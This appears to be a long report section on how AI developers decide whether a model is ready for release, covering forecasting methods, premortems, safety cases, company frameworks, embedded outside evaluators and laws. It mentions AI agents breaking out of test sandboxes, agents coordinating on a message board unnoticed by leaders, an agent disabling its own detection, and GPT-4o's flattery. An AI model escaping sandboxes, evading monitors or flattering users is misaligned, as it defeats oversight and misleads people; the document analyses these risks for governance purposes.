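Mansouri and Arai tested the idea on public scientific data. In Tox21, a dataset on chemicals, they used seven laboratory tests as the benchmark and tried to predict the result of another. Predicting the majority result in each group was wrong for 1.19% of compounds. A more cautious rule, which was to predict only when earlier data made the answer clear and otherwise carry out the extra test, reduced the error rate to 0.027%. In JARVIS, a materials database, the same approach reduced it from 20.3% to 0.128%.

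These reductions are less impressive than they look, because the cautious rule used the measured answer for nearly every case. It made predictions for only 0.66% of the Tox21 compounds and 2.46% of the JARVIS materials, which shows how few decisions the benchmarks could support. Measuring everything else was worth the expense in JARVIS if one measurement cost less than 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision. In Tox21, where the simple rule was seldom wrong, a measurement had to cost less than 1.18% of that cost.

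Choosing the right extra measurement can save much of that expense. In another JARVIS trial, one well-chosen measurement was enough to decide 72.0% of cases, and the decisions were wrong in 0.54% of all cases. A measurement that resembled the existing benchmark was enough to decide 15.1%, and the decisions were wrong in 3.69% of all cases. If the same holds for AI, a developer whose agent has passed five coding tests will probably learn less from a sixth than from a test of whether the agent stays within its instructions.

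It is unclear whether the same holds here, since the data came from chemicals, materials and image classifiers. Those fields have many candidates to compare, while an AI company has only a few models, and no two will have identical results on a long list of tests. The company can still check whether a test is missing by asking its staff if they can describe a model that would get these scores but that they would never want to release.

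### Starting from how similar projects turned out

People planning a project tend to forecast from its details, such as the tasks, the staff and the schedule. The outside view instead starts from how similar projects turned out, and reference class forecasting is a procedure for applying it. The forecaster chooses a class of comparable past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution. The last step, according to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), is to consider whether the project is more or less risky than the projects in the class.

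*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes a large reference class of 172 completed road projects, which forecasters used to work out how often costs exceeded the budget and by how much. With these figures, a planner can add enough money to a budget to have any chosen chance of staying within it.

According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), the method was first used in practice in 2004, for a tram line in Edinburgh. The planners estimated £320 million, made up of a basic cost of £256 million plus 25% for contingencies. Going by past projects, the basic cost needed an extra 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance, which gave about £357 million and £400 million. The reviewers warned that even these figures were probably too low, because the project was at an early stage. The line opened three years late, in 2014, and cost about £628 million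 in 2004 prices, so the adjusted figures were closer than the planners' estimate but still far too low.

A single project is weak evidence about any forecasting method. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examines 39 large British transport projects approved after the government made reference class forecasting compulsory in 2003. They went over budget by 5% on average, compared with 38% in an earlier Treasury study of 50 public projects. The British budgets were meant to give each project a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% did. In the United States, where planners did not use the method, budgets were meant to give a 70% chance, but only 53% of 68 projects stayed within them.

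With 39 projects, 62% is consistent with a true rate of 50%, so the British budgets were about as cautious as intended. A shortfall as large as the American one would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the budgets had been that safe. The before-and-after comparison is weaker because the earlier study covered different kinds of project. Park also counted only completed projects, which left out some of the worst.

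The method corrected the average error but did not make individual British projects much easier to forecast. Their final costs still ranged from 58% below budget to 176% above it. Larger budgets may also encourage people to spend more.

Reference class forecasting can fail if the starting estimate is misleading. Britain's HS2 railway used it, but in May 2026 the government put the cost at £87.7–102.7 billion, far above an earlier budget of £35–45 billion in 2019 prices. *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable?* (Budzier, 2026) argues that the method was sound but the starting estimate was too low, partly because it left out many costs. Budzier heads the firm that supplied the analysis, so he has an interest in defending the method, but the arithmetic supports him. If a project will cost 100 and its planners start from 50, adding 40% raises the estimate to only 70.

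If failures in a developer's earlier products were typically three times as common in use as in testing, multiplying a new system's failure rate in testing by three is a sensible correction. However, it will not help if the tests leave out the most common kind of failure.

Choosing a reference class is harder for AI. *Survival of the Unfittest* acknowledges that precedents are hard to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Suppose a company has released 34 small updates, two of which had serious faults, and six major models, two of which also had serious faults. It is about to release a major model that can work unsupervised for days. The rate of serious faults is 10% for all 40 releases and 33% for the major models. The second class is more relevant, but with only six models the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 78%, and no earlier release had the new model's ability to work unsupervised,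 which is what worries people most.

A team that wants to release the model has a reason to prefer the 10%. The company can guard against this by choosing the reference class before anyone calculates the rates, or by checking whether the choice matters. If the company will accept no more than a 5% risk, both rates are too high, and the team needs strong evidence that this model is safer than its predecessors whichever class it uses.

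According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the outside view can miss unprecedented extreme outcomes, but these are very rare. Such outcomes may be more common in AI, where each generation of models can do things the last could not. A company should still keep a record of its forecasts and their errors, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, because without one it has no reference class.

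### Imagining failure

A premortem is a meeting held before a project starts, in which the leader asks the members to imagine that the project has failed and each member writes down reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it as a way to let people voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

In a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 178 people assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. ISCRAM's *Proceedings Book of Abstracts* reports that people who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than people who criticised it, listed its pros and cons, or listed only its cons. Collins's *The premortem* reports that the drop was about twice as large as with either kind of list. When participants then suggested solutions, their confidence rose again, most in the premortem group.

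In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students assessed a plan for dealing with a security breach at their university. Those who did a premortem, which meant imagining that the plan had failed, lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or those who did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and doing it in a group, but an experiment that small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

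Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Someone who correctly gives a plan a 90% chance of success and then drops to 70% has become less accurate. The flu and security experiments measured how confident people were but did not measure whether they were right.

An experiment with 101 experienced managers and engineers came closer to measuring usefulness. Working in teams, they had to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges, who did not know which method each team had used, rated the risks for creativity and plausibility. Collins reports that premortem teams found more risks that the judges rated highly than brainstorming teams did, and were better at identifying dangers that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise.

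*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports an unwanted effect of premortems in four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced confidence but made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things they could not control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely than others to do anything to improve their results.

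An AI team running a premortem might blame the imagined failure on hostile users or an impatient rival, and then release the product unchanged. The company could guard against this by requiring a test or a change for every plausible reason the team lists. If the list for a hacking evaluation included "the agent reached the internet", the team would check the connection. A premortem takes little enough effort to be worth doing on the present evidence, but the new tests it produces are more valuable than the drop in confidence.

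### Real and assigned dissent

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that groups produced more and better ideas when a member truly disagreed than when someone played the role. This is probably because people know a devil's advocate has to object, so they have less reason to wonder whether she is right.

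The study measured the ideas people produced in a laboratory, not the accuracy of their forecasts. Employees who disagree with their managers also have more to lose than participants in an experiment do. An assigned critic may still be useful if nobody would object otherwise.

Before a release meeting, a company could find out whether its staff disagree by asking each tester privately for the probability of a serious fault and the main reason for it. If nine testers say 2% and one says 40%, the meeting should start with the tester who said 40%. Appointing a devil's advocate does not produce sincere disagreement, and it would have added little before the GPT-4o update because OpenAI's testers already had real doubts.

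### Prediction markets

A prediction market collects private judgements and weights them by how much people will bet. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract trades at 30 cents, the traders as a group put the chance of the event at roughly 30%. An employee who thinks the chance is higher can profit by buying, without contradicting her manager in a meeting.

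Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). The markets beat the companies' expert forecasters, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25%. Because this measure squares each error, a 25% reduction means that typical errors were about 13% smaller.

That gain is useful but too small to turn a very bad forecast into a good one. Google's prediction markets also had an optimistic bias, though such errors generally shrank as traders gained experience. Employees who hope a product will succeed may let that hope affect their bets.

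Prediction markets can work less well for questions about AI releases. A contract on whether the company will withdraw an update within 30 days would settle quickly, but one on a rare disaster might never pay out, so traders would have little reason to study it. The company also has to refund the bets if it cancels the release, so traders care only about cases in which the release goes ahead. If the company will cancel whenever the final tests go badly, the price will reflect the risk of a system that has passed them, which is lower than the risk of releasing the system today. Markets therefore seem better suited to judging frequent product updates than to judging whether a new model could cause a catastrophe.

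### Safety cases

A safety case combines the results of these methods into a written argument for releasing a particular system. It starts with a claim, such as "this agent can work on our internal software for three months without reaching outside computers". It then explains why that claim follows from simpler ones, each of which needs evidence.

| Simpler claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot leave its sandbox | Supervised attempts by the agent to escape |
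| If it leaves, software will detect it | Trials with staged escapes |
| If an alert sounds, someone will stop the agent | Unannounced drills |

The argument is that all three protections would have to fail before the agent could do harm outside. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three will fail only 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that the agent can disable all three by taking over the computer they run on, the risk is at least 5%, about fifty times as high. Writing out the argument lets a reviewer notice that it depends on the failures being independent.

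A safety case for Anthropic's hacking evaluations would have needed evidence that the environments had no connection to the internet, and looking for that evidence might have revealed the open connection.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. This would move the readiness judgement from a model's release to its training. Judging readiness earlier makes sense because a safety case written for a public release would have come too late for that summer's break-ins.

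A safety case is harder to write during training because the model is still changing, and evidence about last week's version may not apply to next week's. The case would need to state when it expires, for instance when the model's score on a hacking test passes a fixed level. The developer would then have to stop training until it had written a new case, so the expiry condition would act as a launch-blocking criterion for further training.

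The best-known warning about safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence's project team. That safety case should have identified the danger of fuel igniting on a hot pipe.

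The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise and was accepted as finished even though many of the hazards were left open or unclassified. NASA's managers had also been reassured by the shuttle's safe returns, but the Nimrod team was writing a document whose purpose was to test such assumptions.

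Safety cases may still be useful despite the accident. It is hard to say how many accidents they prevent, because nobody investigates a crash that was avoided when a safety case revealed a fault. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them, but proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them short and easy to understand. The new name would remind authors to look for danger rather than confirm that there is none.

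AI developers could easily repeat the Nimrod team's mistake. A company that has announced a launch date already believes that its model is safe enough, and its staff, or an AI model, can quickly produce hundreds of pages in support, so the length of a safety argument is a poor sign of its quality. The readiness judgement would be more accurate if the writers had to state what evidence would prove each claim wrong, show that they had looked for it, and treat any hazard still unresolved on the launch date as a reason to wait. They are more likely to do this honestly if the reviewer is independent of the people who want to launch.

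## Who decides, and who checks from outside

Better evidence can improve a company's forecast without changing what the company gains from a release. Suppose a release is worth 50 to a company, and a serious fault would cause losses of 100 for the company and 400 for its users. On average, the company gains by releasing whenever the chance of a fault is below 50%. If it also counted its users' losses, it would release only when the chance was below 10%. A company that correctly estimates the chance at 30% will therefore release, and more evidence will change that decision only if it raises the estimate above 50%.

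The people who want to launch a system often also choose its tests. At a workshop in 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). A company can test its own system in good faith and still miss a fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery.

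Handing the whole decision to an outsider could lead to too much caution instead. Outsiders usually know less about the system, and they may be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful product. In the example, a release with a 5% chance of a fault has an average loss of 25 and a benefit of 50, but a regulator who worried only about faults would still block it. One compromise is to let independent people estimate the risk and delay a launch if necessary, while someone else weighs the risk against the benefits. NASA's independent technical authority was an attempt at something similar.

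### Who can release a model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written framework for deciding whether a model's most serious risks are acceptable. The frameworks leave out many ordinary faults. For example, OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it would not have applied to the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

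| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | An internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts | Internal experts, with outsiders "as needed" |
| Who accepts it | The company's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who else can intervene | A board committee, which can delay a release | The board and a separate trust, whose approval is needed in some cases | Not named |

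Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the advisory group recommends safeguards and the leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the committee could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved, so it can overrule the leadership.

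OpenAI's directors also have an unusual legal duty. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, they required the new company's directors to consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). In principle, this keeps profit out of those decisions. The duty is hard to enforce because a director can usually argue that a launch serves the mission of ensuring that very capable AI benefits all of humanity.

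OpenAI has been changing its arrangements since the summer's incidents. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. It also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This need not weaken the reviews if the new groups do the same work. But the advisory group depends on other staff for its evidence, and those staff may find it harder to press an unwelcome finding if they now report to a manager responsible for launching a product.

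By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from sandboxed research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions must go to them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, is built around Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether each report's risk assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

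The trust is the part of this structure furthest from Anthropic's commercial interests. According to a description quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it was designed so that trustees would have no financial interest in the company and could eventually elect a majority of its board. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. But the trustees usually learn of a decision only after the chief executive has made it.

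Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the vaguest about who has authority. A model that has reached one of the framework's dangerous capability levels can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, but Google DeepMind does not name the people or committee involved. The framework's one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Google DeepMind may have a good procedure, but an outsider could not tell whether the company had followed it.

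### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

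People disagree about how firm the original promise was. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an early description of such policies, under which a company would delay development if needed to get its safeguards ready. The description did not explicitly mention pausing while rivals continued, but the commenter thought it would be odd to read in an exception for that case. The quoted piece also discussed escape clauses, however.

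The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its remaining commitments to delay mostly depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
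- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Both conditions are hard to meet. A model is "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic sees a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that probably comes from automated research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. Leading US developers are also so evenly matched that Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind.

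Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it can still pause when neither condition applies, and its delay of pretraining in November is an example. But an optional pause gives outsiders less assurance than a promised one. The counterargument is that a company might break a strict promise if keeping it meant losing its place in the industry, so a modest promise that it keeps is worth more.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that a rival's release would already have raised the danger, which would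 limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it.

Google DeepMind routinely considers rivals' weaker safeguards when it assesses risk. If other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected, it considers the extra risk from its own release likely to be low. Anthropic treats this argument as an exception. If it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve, and the Risk Report must explain how Anthropic compared itself with its competitors.

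The reasoning is valid if anyone who wants to misuse a model can already do so with a rival's. It works less well if safeguards fail only some of the time. Suppose an attacker tries three companies' models, whose safeguards fail 1%, 1% and 10% of the time, independently. The chance that at least one fails is about 12%. If one of the two stricter companies relaxes its safeguards until they fail 9% of the time, its safeguards are still stronger than the weakest company's, but the attacker's chance of success rises to about 19%. The rule about staying ahead of the worst rival would allow this change. OpenAI's rule against raising the overall risk should forbid it, but only if the company estimates the risk correctly while it has a product waiting for release.

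### What an outside check found in hospitals

The Epic sepsis model shows how much a developer's figures can differ from an outsider's. Epic, which sells medical records software, built the model to estimate hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although little independent evidence of its accuracy had been published.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured how often the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%. They found a rate of 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported.

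With an alarm threshold in the range that Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis (67%). Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already treated many of those promptly. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so a hospital would have had to look into about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the doctors might have missed.

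Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical setup, without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a reasonable objection to the alarm figures, because a different threshold would have given fewer alerts or fewer missed cases. But a different threshold would not have prevented the fall to 63%, since that measure compares patients' scores without using a threshold.

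Part of the explanation may be that the model used doctors' own actions. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which often means the doctor already suspects an infection. In a later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors had recognised the illness, and the model did about as well as chance.

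In 2022 STAT reported that Epic had revised the model, made it less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results therefore do not show how well the newer version works. If each hospital trains its own version, one hospital's results may not show much about another's, so each will need to check its own.

The Michigan researchers could do this work because the hospital had the model's scores and the patients' records, and did not need Epic's permission to publish. Someone who wants to check a frontier developer's judgement that a system is ready usually has to ask the developer for the evidence.

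### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI promised to do the same. Reuters then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets (carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

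On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six of METR's staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can see | Who controls publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrow investigation requires | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
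| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can challenge publicly | – |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as the second level | METR |

SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. An unpublished review can still help a company correct a mistake. But if an evaluator needs permission to publish and stays silent, the public can't tell whether it found nothing or was not allowed to report what it found.

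METR's terms are much closer to those of the Michigan researchers. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them, without revealing what was redacted. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits. The architecture details could matter to a risk assessment, since a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

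METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to WPXI, the researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. An outsider with only the released models could have measured their abilities, but could hardly have found out how much of the research AI was doing.

The finding also bears on Anthropic's policy. One of the two ways a model can count as "highly capable" is if AI progress runs at double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. METR's estimate is similar but uses a different baseline and covers only well-specified tasks, so it does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Crossing it would activate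 the company's commitments to delay, and would require an outside review if redactions removed important information from a Risk Report. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, but METR's report gives outsiders some evidence to question that decision.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can see only a small part of what a frontier developer does. Anthropic had compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. Krell replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of examined procedures. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants their number to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand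 of Black Hills Information Security is more enthusiastic and hopes the arrangement will become standard.

The number of evaluators matters less if staff can tell them where to look. At OpenAI, on-call staff knew about the agents' message board weeks before the leaders did. An evaluator who asked those staff what had worried them lately might have learned of it without reading any transcripts. This is a good reason to interview staff privately, which METR had proposed as a condition of such work. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

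A review can also come too late to affect the decision it concerns, though it can still improve the next one. METR's researchers had six days to examine the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, and they arrived after the event. Under Anthropic's policy, formal outside reviewers get a Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board's review. Evaluators who work inside the company could raise a problem earlier, although Anthropic's executives would still decide what to do about it.

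Some evaluators also have other business with the company they assess. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, doing the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

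Anthropic has a stricter rule for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. They must have no financial interest in the company, and their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. A business partner probably would not qualify, though Accenture has a different role. Accenture may still do careful work, since it has many other clients and a reputation to protect. But if it reports that all is well, readers will reasonably give that less weight than the same report from METR.

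Even METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A company that chooses its evaluators can pick people it expects to be sympathetic, and evaluators who hope for another invitation may soften their criticism. Anthropic's trust has to approve the reviewers of Risk Reports, which reduces the risk of sympathetic picks. Several funders, or a regulator that assigned evaluators to companies, could reduce the pressure to soften criticism.

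### Other routes for bad news

#### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to more people later, so that it can find faults before they affect many people. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way in June 2026, starting with a small group of trusted partners and coordinating the rollout with the US government, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI expected to open the models to ChatGPT users in the following weeks. It warned that the new safeguards, which it was still refining, might block or delay some legitimate requests during the preview.

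A small first stage usually reveals common faults but can easily miss rare ones. The first users may also differ from later ones. OpenAI's partners used GPT-5.6 through Codex and a programming interface, so they probably had few conversations about self-harm, where the model later did worse than its predecessor in tests. A better second stage would include some ordinary users, and the company would decide beforehand which results would stop it from going further.

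#### Incident reports

A developer can also learn from other developers' failures, but only if they report them, which Google was slow to do after Gemini's break-ins.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles incidents. It may learn of one from automated monitoring, its employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then judge how severe the incident is, look for the cause, and work out whether any law requires a report. Near misses may go unreported at this last step because laws tend to define reportable incidents by the damage they do. Yet near misses are often the most useful incidents to share, since nobody has yet suffered serious harm. California's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, is mostly about deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a developer could doubt whether it covers a break-in that injured nobody.

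#### Protection for employees who object

Employees may have the best evidence against a launch but also the most to lose by revealing it. The public learned of Andrew Norden's criticism of Watson only because somebody gave his slides to journalists about a year after he had presented them.

Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and gives them more than one person to report to. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly summary of all complaints. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

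These protections help only employees who know enough to object. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to show the unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. Now it must show that version to at least 200 of them, and the rest get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic's reason is that some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. This is a real concern, since Anthropic is also trying to prevent the theft of its models. A serious omission would still be hard to hide from 200 people, but they should include some who do not work for the managers whose judgement the report defends.

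An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but it does not assess whether the resulting decisions were right. A company could follow all its procedures, as the shuttle's managers mostly did, and still misjudge the risk.

### What the law requires

A law can improve a readiness judgement by requiring a company to state its standard, letting someone else examine the evidence, or giving someone else the power to stop a release. The first is by far the least intrusive.

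| | What the developer must do | Who can enforce it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | The state's attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish its safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours | State authorities | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
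| EU AI Act, for the most capable general models | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | The European Commission | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls and a board committee, and appoint an external auditor | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Signed in September 2026 |

California's act mainly holds a company to its own statements. OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the act and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It must also write down why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This second requirement is valuable because the company has to say in advance what would prove it wrong.

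OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable. The framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a far lower threshold than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This definition establishes which risks to assess, but not how likely such an incident may be before the company has to stop, so two companies could obey the act and accept very different levels of risk.

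The act also protects employees who work on the most serious risks and report them to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. This protection is stronger than a company's promise because an employee can enforce it in court.

New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents would matter most when other developers could be running the same risk, as Irregular's customers were. But a fast report to the state would help those developers only if the state warned them.

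The EU goes further because the Commission can examine the evidence itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so these powers work mostly as a threat. A company that expects an official to review its test results has a reason to judge them more carefully before release.

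Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI committed to external auditors in the White House accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. It could establish useful habits, and a company that ignored it would suffer some embarrassment. But it is not legally enforceable, and Tom's Guide notes that companies still largely control what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they make public.

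Amodei has proposed a federal law that would cover what these arrangements leave to the developer. WPXI reports that the law would require embedded evaluators and testing by government agencies or organisations they license. It would also block developers from training or deploying models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Licensed testers would have less reason to please a developer than testers it had chosen, but they could still come to depend on the industry for work. An agency could avoid this by assigning testers to companies, though it would sometimes send people who did not know the system well. The power to block a model would also make testers' mistakes more harmful. A false alarm could keep a useful product off the market for months, while in a published review it would embarrass the company. The law would therefore need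 a quick appeals process, and the agency would have to publish its thresholds before testing, as a careful developer should.
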